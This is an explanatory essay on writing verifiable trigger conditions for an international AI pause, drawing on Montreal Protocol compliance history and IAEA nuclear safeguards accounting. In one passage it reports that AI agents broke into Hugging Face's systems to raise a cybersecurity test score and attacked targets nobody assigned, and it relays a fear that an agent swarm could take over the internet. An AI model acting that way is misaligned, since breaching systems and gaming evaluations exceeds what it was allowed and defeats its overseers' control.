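# Writing verifiable trigger conditions for an international pause in AI development

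## What a trigger condition is, and where proposals for an AI pause stand

A trigger condition, or tripwire, is the clause in an agreement that specifies what someone must observe, and with what certainty, before an obligation begins. Treaties that protect the ozone layer, keep nuclear material out of weapons or limit arms contain many such clauses. Since 2023, researchers and, more recently, the heads of some AI companies have proposed international agreements on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Some of these proposals call for a pause, in which developers stop training or releasing more capable models until they have met agreed safety conditions. Whoever drafts such an agreement must define what would start the pause in terms that rival governments can check and cannot easily evade.

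A small example shows what the clause needs. Two farmers draw on the same well and promise each other to stop irrigating if it runs low. The promise is worth little as it stands, since each will have his own idea of "low". A version they could hold each other to has six parts:

1. The quantity observed: the depth of the water below the rim of the well.
2. The limit: ten metres.
3. The source of the data: a gauge that the county water office reads every Monday.
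4. The adjudicator, who decides whether the condition has been met: the county engineer.
5. The deadline: both pumps stop within a day of the engineer's notice.
6. The default outcome, which applies if nobody acts or the parties cannot agree: if no reading has arrived by noon on Tuesday, both pumps stop anyway.

The farmers care whether the well will run dry before the harvest. Nobody can measure that in June, so they use the water's depth as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the danger. The gauge can also be wrong. If the water stands at 9.8 metres and the gauge shows 10.1, the pumps stop although the water never passed the limit, which is a false alarm. If the water stands at 10.2 metres and the gauge shows 9.9, the pumps keep running, which is a miss. Farmers who fear misses more than false alarms can stop the pumps when the gauge shows 9.5 metres. Even with a perfect gauge, the proxy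 can mislead, because a wet July might refill a well that stood at eleven metres.

Someone other than the party bound by such a clause must be able to observe the condition, and the result must be hard to dispute in good faith. The clause must also be hard to evade in bad faith through vague wording, withheld data or silence, tactics known as strategic ambiguity. The county's gauge and a figure in metres meet the first two requirements, but evasion is harder to prevent. A farmer might claim that watering a kitchen garden is not "irrigating", or lock his gate to prevent a reading. The default outcome deals with the locked gate, because a missing reading stops the pumps, but the clause needs a better definition of "irrigating" to settle whether the kitchen garden counts.

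### Why attach a condition to a pause

A government that signs an immediate pause makes sacrifices at once, and must already believe in the danger. Under a conditional pause, it gives up much less until the evidence arrives. Governments that think dangerous AI is a year away and governments that think it is decades away can sign the same text, even though only the first group expects the pause to take effect. They have to agree on what evidence would justify a pause, which is easier than agreeing on a forecast.

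The bargain has drawbacks. Monitoring must begin on the first day, long before any pause. A pause that waits for evidence may also start too late. A government that signed because it expected no pause will have a strong reason to contest a finding that the trigger condition has been met, so some of the dispute moves from the signing of the treaty to its application.

The idea first took shape as a scheme for companies in 2023, when Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed that developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons. When a model fails the tests, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and publishes no related research. The other developers learn of the result and pause similar work. The model's developer then analyses the capability and adds safeguards,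 and work resumes only once the models reach safety thresholds. The scheme could rest on public pressure alone, an agreement among developers, contracts with a single auditor who tests every developer's models, or law.

Alaga and Schuett named the trigger as one of the main differences between their scheme and the general moratorium that others were calling for that year. They also cited a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that laboratories should pause development on detecting "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". This shows support for a conditional pause among experts, not governments, and respondents could have interpreted "sufficiently" differently. The scheme leaves the same gap because it does not set the limit at which a model fails a test. Alaga and Schuett called the definition of a failed test one of the scheme's most important and most difficult parts. A pause is so intrusive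 that the limit should be very high, but a high limit lets more dangerous models through.

Two years later Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, proposed a conditional treaty between states. Once the computation used to train a model passes a set amount, its developer must undergo audits of the model, information security and company governance. A network of AI safety institutes, the bodies that several governments have set up to study and test advanced models, supervises the audits and can pause development if the risks are unacceptable. The attraction for a hesitant government is that passing the compute limit leads to an audit rather than an automatic pause.

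The second stage is the weak one because deciding what is "unacceptable" takes judgement, while training compute can be measured. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the tools for making this judgement are poor. They describe model testing as an immature science and cite the UK institute's view that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also report a disagreement over the burden of proof. Righetti, one of the writers they review, wants tests whose results would persuade policymakers and the public that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon. Miotti and Wasil, who have drafted their own treaty, want developers to supply positive evidence of safety. When the evidence is unclear, development continues if the regulator must prove danger but stops if the developer must prove safety.

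### The argument inside the industry and around it

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on techniques and institutions to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing here means deliberately slowing the advance of frontier capabilities, and a pause is its strongest form. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

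As The Decoder pointed out, the signatories asked for the ability to slow or stop AI development if necessary, not for a pause itself, and they agree on little else. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that survival depends on coordinating to slow the AI race. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, wrote more cautiously of a "possible need for coordination mechanisms".

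That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So at least one company has already paused on its own judgement, with no written condition for starting or ending the pause. In the prisoner's dilemma the headline refers to, every lab might prefer a joint slowdown, but each gains by carrying on when the others stop.

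In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in the Hugging Face breach a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet. Calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense to him because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan begins by giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then adopt common standards and limits, and those countries would later make agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can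 be verified.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarised Amodei's ranking of possible international agreements by difficulty. The most feasible is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons. It would be harder for the United States and its adversaries to agree on testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop improved versions of themselves, would be harder still, and a full pause would be even harder than that. Amodei argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast, and that doing so might add a great deal of safety. He compared the speed limit with Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent.

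The more a proposal restricts AI development, the more it needs a good trigger condition. A ban on weapons uses applies from the first day, so it needs no trigger. Testing before release constrains developers only if the parties have agreed which results block a release. A limit on the speed of AI development requires a measure of that speed and someone both sides trust to apply it.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He prefers legislation that would, among other things, impose a waiting period before a new model may help to build the next one. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.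 That is a trigger condition of a sort, but Anthropic alone would monitor the condition and decide whether it had been met.

The AI Futures Project, a group that models the course of AI development, wants nearly the reverse order. On the group's behalf, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Much of the disagreement is about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks a year or two would achieve a lot. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a purely domestic slowdown cannot provide enough time. If Lifland is right, an agreement with China is close to unavoidable, whether or not the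 United States should pause first.

Even an immediate pause needs conditions for ending it. Lifland would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing to China, if the negotiations fail and the Chinese leadership "seems determined to race". Two honest observers could disagree for months about whether the second condition is met. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* identifies the same difficulty in rules that depend on risk assessments. It describes a well-run scheme of that kind as ideal, but warns that risk assessment is subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could therefore distort it.

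### Washington and Beijing

The US administration resists any slowdown, largely citing China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that keeping American laboratories ahead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models already used for cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). President Trump also expects enormous benefits from AI and thinks the companies can police themselves. Some experts respond to the long-standing worry that a pause would give China the advantage by proposing a deal modelled on nuclear arms control, with verification and mutual constraint (Fortune, 2026).

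Trump put the last of these beliefs in writing on September 29, when he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor checks again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they reveal.

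The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start". Of the six parts, the accord provides sources of data and something close to an adjudicator, the board committee, though that committee belongs to the company it judges. Mascellino describes a duty to remedy problems, but no stated finding obliges a company to stop.

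China's leadership speaks more favorably of common rules. In July Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and in November he urged China and the United States to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These aims specify no quantity or limit. On September 24, during Xi's state visit to Washington, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

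The visit nevertheless produced a dialogue on AI and a hotline for incidents. Economic officials had already met in New York to discuss sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two governments' announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House described a channel for "SI incidents" and a next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council referred to "AI incidents" and an exchange "in November 2026". These differences are harmless when governments only mean to talk, but if a clause obliged one of them to stop training its best model, a lawyer could exploit the difference between "SI" and "AI".

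The hotline might one day supply data for a trigger condition. On its own, it carries only what each government chooses to send about its own laboratories, so it fails the test of outside observation. A government that sends nothing also faces no consequence.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation of AI but told NBC that both sides favoured at least minimal guardrails, though they had not discussed what those would be. EconoTimes noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. Bessent did report one substantive agreement, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

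## The Montreal Protocol: limits on production and an independent check in the air

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer and damage crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, destroy ozone, and so do halons, used in fire extinguishers. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit both. They later extended the treaty to other chemicals and turned the limits into complete phase-outs. Since then the parties (the states that have joined) have dealt with a large producer that announced it would break the rules and with factories that broke them in secret.

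### Counting chemicals instead of damage

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, as proxies for the damage they cause. Ozone loss itself would have been a poor basis for the limit. CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs, stays in the air for about 50 years, so the damage in any one year reflects decades of emissions from every country, and no measurement of the ozone layer could show how much of the loss one country caused. Emissions are also hard to count, because the gases leak from millions of refrigerators and foam-filled walls. Production and trade are easier to track, because far fewer factories make the chemicals and customs officers can record what crosses a border.

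"Consumption" has a special meaning here. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), whose Ozone Secretariat serves the treaty, publishes its text article by article. UNEP's *Article 1* defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and production as the amount made minus any amount destroyed by an approved method. Nobody has to find out who used the chemical or for what. UNEP's *Article 3* then weights each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP), the damage that a tonne of it does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. For each group of chemicals:

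consumption = sum of [ODP × (production + imports − exports)]

Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, imports 20 tonnes of CFC-115 and exports 30 tonnes of CFC-11. Annex A of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2000) lists the ozone-depleting potentials (ODPs) of the three chemicals as 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, respectively. Weighted by these values, production is 100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140, imports are 20 × 0.6 = 12, and exports are 30 × 1.0 = 30. The country's consumption is 140 + 12 − 30 = 122 ODP tonnes. It may replace one CFC with another, provided the weighted total stays within the limit.

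Under the formula, a country could at first lower its calculated consumption by exporting to a state outside the treaty, which faced no limit. From 1993, Article 3 stopped countries from subtracting these exports from their totals. The formula still leaves out chemicals inside finished products, so a refrigerator can cross a border without its coolant counting as an import. It also counts a tonne in the year a factory makes it, although the gas may not escape from a foam panel for decades. Scientists call the gas that has been produced but not yet released the "bank".

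### The clauses that act as triggers

The protocol's first trigger determined when the treaty itself would take effect. UNEP's *Article 16* set the date at 1 January 1989, provided that at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified and that together they accounted for at least two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. They met the condition in time; otherwise, the treaty would have taken effect ninety days after they did. The consumption requirement mattered more than the number of ratifications, because without it eleven small consumers could have brought the treaty into force with little effect on the problem. Because 1986 was already over, no government could change its share of that year's total by producing more or less.

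UNEP's *Article 2*, in the 1987 version, froze each industrialised country's CFC consumption at its 1986 level, then lowered the limit to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. Unusually, the last cut would take effect by default "unless the Parties decide otherwise". Deciding otherwise required two thirds of the votes cast, from states that also represented two thirds of the parties' consumption, so a deadlocked meeting would have left the cut in place.

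Under UNEP's *Article 5*, as signed in 1987, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person each year could delay its cuts by ten years. For a country of ten million people, that limit is 3,000 ODP tonnes a year. A country that exceeded the limit within the first ten years lost the delay. After the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays poorer countries' costs of compliance, such a country also lost its claim to new projects from the fund.

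So a good deal of money and time depended on dividing one reported figure by another. In 1995 five developing countries stood above the line, according to Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*. Kuwait then reported a typographical error in its halon data, and Lebanon disputed its population figure. Each correction put the country back under the line. Both may have been honest, and a small error in halon data can change a country's total considerably, because one common halon has an ODP of 10. But the committee that oversees compliance had advised the Secretariat to use a country's own data where they conflicted with the United Nations' population figures, and it had never checked whether any reported data were true. A government above the line had a strong reason to look only for errors that made its result too high.

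The parties were stricter about missing figures. Mauritania had persistently failed to report its baseline data, the figures for the reference year, so the same committee recommended that it lose its status as a developing country under Article 5. Victor records that the data arrived within days. As with the locked gate in the example of the well, a penalty for not answering produced an answer. The threat covered only baseline data, and by 1995 about half the parties had still not sent their annual reports for 1993.

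One later trigger protects the party that invokes it. Under UNEP's current *Article 5*, a developing country may notify the Secretariat that it cannot comply because it has not received the promised money or technology. The notification alone prevents anyone from using the non-compliance procedure against that country until the parties next meet, when they decide together whether the protection continues.

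### Tightening a limit without a new treaty

A limit fixed in 1987 could reflect only the science of 1987. UNEP's *Article 6* therefore obliges the parties to reassess the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, on the basis of scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must appoint panels of experts at least a year before each assessment. The panels' findings do not change any limit by themselves. They give the parties grounds for an adjustment under Article 2(9), which works as follows:

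1. The Secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, they vote. The 1987 text required two thirds of the votes cast, from states with at least half of the parties' total consumption.
4. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the official notice goes out.

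No parliament has to ratify the result, and a government that cannot accept it has to leave the treaty. The parties used this power at once, moving the 50% cut in CFCs forward from July 1998 to January 1995 at their London meeting. They agreed to this on 29 June 1990, and it took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). In Copenhagen in 1992, they required industrialised countries to phase out CFCs completely by 1 January 1996.

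An adjustment can be as small as a change to a single number. UNEP's 1995 *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaces "three point one" with "two point eight" in the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, the less damaging chemicals that industry used as a stopgap.

The voting rule has changed since 1987. UNEP's current *Article 2* still requires two thirds of the votes, but it replaces the consumption test with separate majorities among developing countries and among all other countries. Under the old rule, a state that cut its consumption had less weight in the next vote, so the states slowest to cut would have gained influence over how fast everyone had to cut.

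Adding a chemical to the treaty is slower because it requires an amendment. *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman 1996) explains that an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it, while an adjustment binds them all. The Copenhagen meeting produced both. Russia had not ratified the Copenhagen amendment by mid-1996, so the controls on newly listed chemicals did not apply to it, but the faster phase-out of CFCs did. The parties therefore cannot make a reluctant member control a new chemical by voting, although they can vote to tighten its limits on chemicals it already controls.

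### Russia, 1995

The phase-out date of 1 January 1996 led to the first serious test of the non-compliance procedure. Under UNEP's *Annex IV*, a case can open when another party submits its concerns with supporting evidence, when the Secretariat raises a problem it notices in the reports, or when a state declares that it cannot comply despite its best efforts. The Implementation Committee, made up of ten elected parties, examines the case and seeks an "amicable solution". It can collect information inside a country only if that country invites it. The state concerned may join the Committee's discussion but may not help draft its recommendations. The Meeting of the Parties, where every member state has a seat, then makes the decision. The possible responses are assistance, a caution, and suspension of rights under the treaty, including trading rights.

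Russia mattered because it made about 10% of the world's ozone-depleting substances in 1992, according to the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects, and because it supplied most of the former Soviet Union. In October 1994, Russia warned the other parties that it might miss the deadline. In May 1995, it joined Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine in asking for relief, and requested up to five more years for itself. Werksman reports that Russia also admitted it had met its earlier targets because its industry had collapsed, not because its policies had worked. It argued that the end of the Soviet Union was *force majeure*, an event beyond its control that should excuse it.

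Russia had meant to take its request directly to the Meeting of the Parties. The Committee instead treated the request as a declaration of non-compliance under the third route, which brought Russia into the procedure without anyone having to accuse it. The Committee and the Russian delegation could not agree on monitoring and trade, so the recommendations went forward without Russia's full consent.

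UNEP's *Decision VII/18*, which the parties adopted in December 1995, notes that Russia complied in 1995 but that the parties expect it to be in breach in 1996. It allows Russia to export controlled substances to the industrialised parties among the former Soviet republics, provided nobody re-exports them. It recommends international aid, but makes payment depend on Russia settling any questions about its reports and actions with the Committee. It grants no extension. Russia objected and demanded a vote. The Secretariat replied that, by the practice of these meetings, a single objection did not prevent consensus, and the decision stood.

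The decision's wording was weaker than the procedure. Werksman doubted that it imposed any ban, because it specified where Russia could export but did not prohibit any destinations. Some developing countries, which competed with Russia for the same customers, had wanted an explicit ban on its exports to the developing world, but the decision did not mention those exports. Russia did restrict its exports afterwards, which suggests that the promise of money influenced it more than the wording did. Russia had also ignored repeated requests for its baseline data, even as estimates, until the Committee made the data a condition for approving its plan.

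A year later, UNEP's *Decision VIII/25* recorded that Russia was in breach, based on Russia's own statements. Russia should have consumed nothing in 1996 apart from exempted essential uses, but it reported 13,955 ODP tonnes, none of them exempt, according to UNEP's *Decision X/26*. Its consumption of CFCs had still fallen, from 20,990 ODP tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996. It produced 16,770 tonnes of CFCs that year, so its net exports were 4,425 tonnes by the treaty's formula. The parties decided to treat Russia as a member in good standing while it kept to its new schedule, and warned that they might restrict its trade if it did not.

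According to UNEP's *Decision XIII/17*, Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000 but closed its CFC production on 20 December 2000. The environmental news service edie reported that donors had agreed to compensate the factories' owners, and quoted UNEP's director as saying that the closures would remove half of the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons. In *Decision XIV/35*, the parties accepted Russia's data for 2001 as confirmation that the phase-out was complete.

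Russia was never granted five extra years, but it finished its phase-out almost exactly five years late. It is hard to say how much the procedure shortened the delay. In 1995 the chair of the expert group on the former communist economies expected Russia to be up to four years late without aid. Russia received aid and was later than that, though the agreement to pay for the closures came only in October 1998. The same group had remarked that doing nothing might speed up the phase-out by driving the companies that depended on the chemicals out of business. The parties did keep a major producer inside the treaty, reporting every year, with a closing date and donors prepared to pay for the closures.

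All of this depended on Russia's own figures. Victor found that many observers privately doubted them and that nobody had an independent way to check. The Secretariat looked for implausible numbers and chased missing ones, but reported only the missing ones to the Committee. No party had formally challenged another's data. The parties had nothing like the material accounting of nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors compare a state's records with their own measurements. The parties have since become stricter about states that fail to reply. Under UNEP's *Annex II* (1998), a complaint by one party against another goes to the Committee within six months, whether or not the accused state has replied. This rule does not solve the problem of a prompt but false reply, for which the useful evidence came from outside the treaty.

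### CFC-11 in the air

Since 2010 the ban on making CFCs for uses that release them has covered the whole world, and reported production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) kept measuring the gas at remote sites around the world. Scientists can use these measurements to work out emissions without relying on government reports. Natural processes remove about 2% of the CFC-11 in the air each year. In round numbers, if the air holds 5,000 gigagrams (a gigagram is a thousand tonnes), about 100 should disappear in a year. If the total falls by only 35, people must have released about 65.

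This is also why the new emissions were easy to miss. The concentration of CFC-11 kept falling, but more slowly than before (Associated Press, 2018), so on a chart the treaty still appeared to be working.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues found that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, after which the decline slowed by about half (*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, 2018). Two other observations indicated that people were releasing more of the gas. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by about 50%, and most industry is in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 also began to rise and fall together with other industrial gases. Using a simple model, the researchers estimated that emissions after 2012 were 13 ± 5 gigagrams a year higher than before, an increase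 of about 25%.

The slower decline had two possible innocent explanations. Changes in atmospheric circulation could have contributed, and a more detailed model showed that they might account for as much as half of the apparent increase in emissions. The bank could also have begun to leak faster, for example as builders demolished old insulated walls. Montzka and colleagues judged that the increase was unrelated to past production and concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist not involved in the work, called it "rogue production" in comments to the Associated Press.

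Global measurements could not show where the CFC-11 came from. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby, Park and colleagues used two stations close enough to the source to detect individual plumes of polluted air, one on the South Korean island of Jeju and one on the Japanese island of Hateruma. They combined the readings with models of the wind to trace the plumes back to the regions they had crossed. Emissions from eastern mainland China were 7 ± 3 gigagrams a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The researchers found no significant increase anywhere else they could observe, but large parts of the world have no station near enough to detect one, so the source of the rest remained unknown.

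Emissions then fell by 18 ± 6 gigagrams between 2018 and 2019, to 52 ± 10 gigagrams, about the average for 2008–2012. Publicity and enforcement are the likely reasons, but the measurements show only that most of the unreported production had probably stopped.

Air measurements therefore revealed secret production that about twelve years of near-zero production reports had not, but they did so slowly. Rigby, in *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*, dates the slower decline from 2013, and the discovery was published in May 2018, so the secret producers had at least five years before anyone published evidence against them. Scientists took another year to name a region, and they still could not name a factory. The discovery also did not trigger any action by itself, because no clause of the protocol ties an obligation to the concentration of a gas in the air.

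A delay of that length is tolerable for ozone because the harm builds up over decades and the excess emissions were a fraction of what the world had once emitted. More emissions will follow, because by the start of 2020 the episode had added between 90 and 725 gigagrams of CFC-11 to the bank. The range is wide because instruments detect only gas that has escaped, and much of what the factories made is probably still sealed in foam.

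## Nuclear safeguards: exact quantities and a political finding

It took years to expose the secret CFC-11 factories, and the ozone layer could withstand that delay. But a state that has plutonium and a finished bomb design might need only weeks to build a weapon. The designers of nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states keep nuclear material out of weapons, therefore had to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly inspectors must notice the loss.

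The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 bars all but five of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons and requires the members it bars to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The model for their agreements, IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), gives the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Diversion means putting material to a forbidden use. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) explains that inspectors are unlikely ever to find an actual bomb, so the words "purposes unknown" spare them an impossible standard of proof.

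### Putting numbers on "no diversion"

The model agreement contains no figure for "timely" or "significant". The IAEA supplied the figures itself, so in principle it can revise them without renegotiating every agreement. It defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, lists the current values:

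- 8 kilograms of plutonium.
- 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% uranium-235). A stock of 125 kilograms enriched to 20% contains exactly this much.
- 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

In the 1970s, an expert advisory group recommended such values as estimates of what a state would need for its first bomb, including material lost in processing and machining. Moore rejects the common descriptions of 8 kilograms as the amount in a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki, which held about 6, and as the minimum for any bomb.

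The timeliness goals depend on how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and one year for uranium that a state would first have to enrich. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency assumes the state already has the necessary plants, has practised on dummy parts and has built the rest of the bomb. The IAEA estimates that such a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, so inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still detect the loss after the bomb was ready.

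Critics also think the quantities are too high. The same work cites estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a bomb needs between 1 and 6 kilograms of plutonium, depending on its power and its makers' skill. The US Department of Energy's own figure is 4 kilograms. The IAEA also applies its goal to each accounting area separately, so a state could take 5 kilograms from each of two plants and stay below the limit in both.

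The main argument for keeping the figures is financial. Moore points out that halving the quantity for plutonium would require an agency that is chronically short of funds to inspect about twice as often. That is a reason to tolerate the risk, but it isn't evidence that 7 missing kilograms are harmless.

### Material unaccounted for

Inspectors can count fuel rods and seal them. They cannot count powders, liquids and gases, and *Unsafeguardable* identifies the plants that handle nuclear material in these forms, for enrichment, reprocessing and fuel manufacture, as the most difficult to safeguard. (Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent fuel.) There the inspectors work like auditors in a warehouse. For each area of the plant, and for each accounting period, they calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

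MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant opens the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,900 and has 390 left at the end. Its MUF is 300 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 390 = 10 kilograms. That exceeds a significant quantity, but every figure in the sum comes from a measurement, and every measurement has an error. If the four errors are independent, the standard error of the MUF, written σ, is:

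σ = √(σ²opening + σ²receipts + σ²shipments + σ²closing)

When nothing is missing, the material unaccounted for (MUF) lies within one standard error of zero about two thirds of the time. The IAEA model agreement therefore requires the agency to state the accuracy of each MUF along with the amount.

Now take a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, the design capacity of the Japanese reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, and suppose the standard error is 1% of that, or 80 kilograms. The inspectors have to choose an alarm level, the MUF at which they start asking questions. If they will accept a false alarm in 5% of the years when nothing is missing, they must set it at 1.645σ, or about 132 kilograms. Even a real loss of 132 kilograms would then escape them half the time, because the errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To have a 95% chance of an alarm, the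 loss must be another 1.645σ higher:

smallest reliably detectable loss = 3.29σ = 3.29 × 80 ≈ 263 kilograms

That is about 33 significant quantities. If someone took only 8 kilograms, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%.

If the alarm level were lowered to 8 kilograms, a plant that had lost no plutonium would set off an alarm in 46% of years and a plant that had lost 8 kilograms would do so in 50%, so an alarm would barely distinguish between them. Lowering the level catches more losses but causes more false alarms, and only better measurement reduces both kinds of error. Detecting a loss of 8 kilograms at the original odds would require reducing the standard error to about 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03% of the year's plutonium.

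Closing the accounts every month helps but does not solve the problem. A month's plutonium is about 667 kilograms, so an error of 1% is 6.7 kilograms and the reliably detectable loss falls to 22 kilograms. But twelve tests a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, give a plant with no missing plutonium a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. A badly calibrated instrument also errs in the same direction every month, so its errors accumulate instead of cancelling out. A thief can also avoid detection by taking a little at a time.

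Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out the problem in 1990, in a paper that *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* describes as seminal. The problem has also arisen in practice. In 2003 Japan disclosed a shortfall of 206 kilograms of plutonium, about 3% of the amount in the fuel that its older reprocessing plant at Tokai had handled since 1977. The government later attributed most of the shortfall to waste, radioactive decay and poor estimates. This explanation was probably true, and no finding against Japan followed, but no one could have settled the matter from the accounts alone.

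The IAEA replies that it does not rely on accounts alone. The model agreement gives accounting "fundamental importance" and adds containment and surveillance. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras watch the routes by which material could leave. In large plants, sensors also track the liquid in the tanks continuously, so a thief would have to defeat several systems at once. These measures work well against someone who carries out a container, but less well against an operator who understates how much plutonium enters the plant, and cameras cannot measure how many kilograms are missing. The measures let the agency be much more confident than the arithmetic alone would allow, but part of that confidence rests on judgement.

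### From an anomaly to the Security Council

If inspectors find a loss they cannot explain, or traces of uranium where the state declared none, Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute governs what happens next. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, divides the process into five steps in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*.

1. The inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the agency.
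2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors, on which 35 member states sit.
3. The Board decides whether to make a formal finding of non-compliance.
4. If it does, it calls on the state to remedy the breach "forthwith".
5. It reports the breach to all IAEA members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

The fifth step is compulsory once the Board has made a finding, but the Statute sets no deadline for it.

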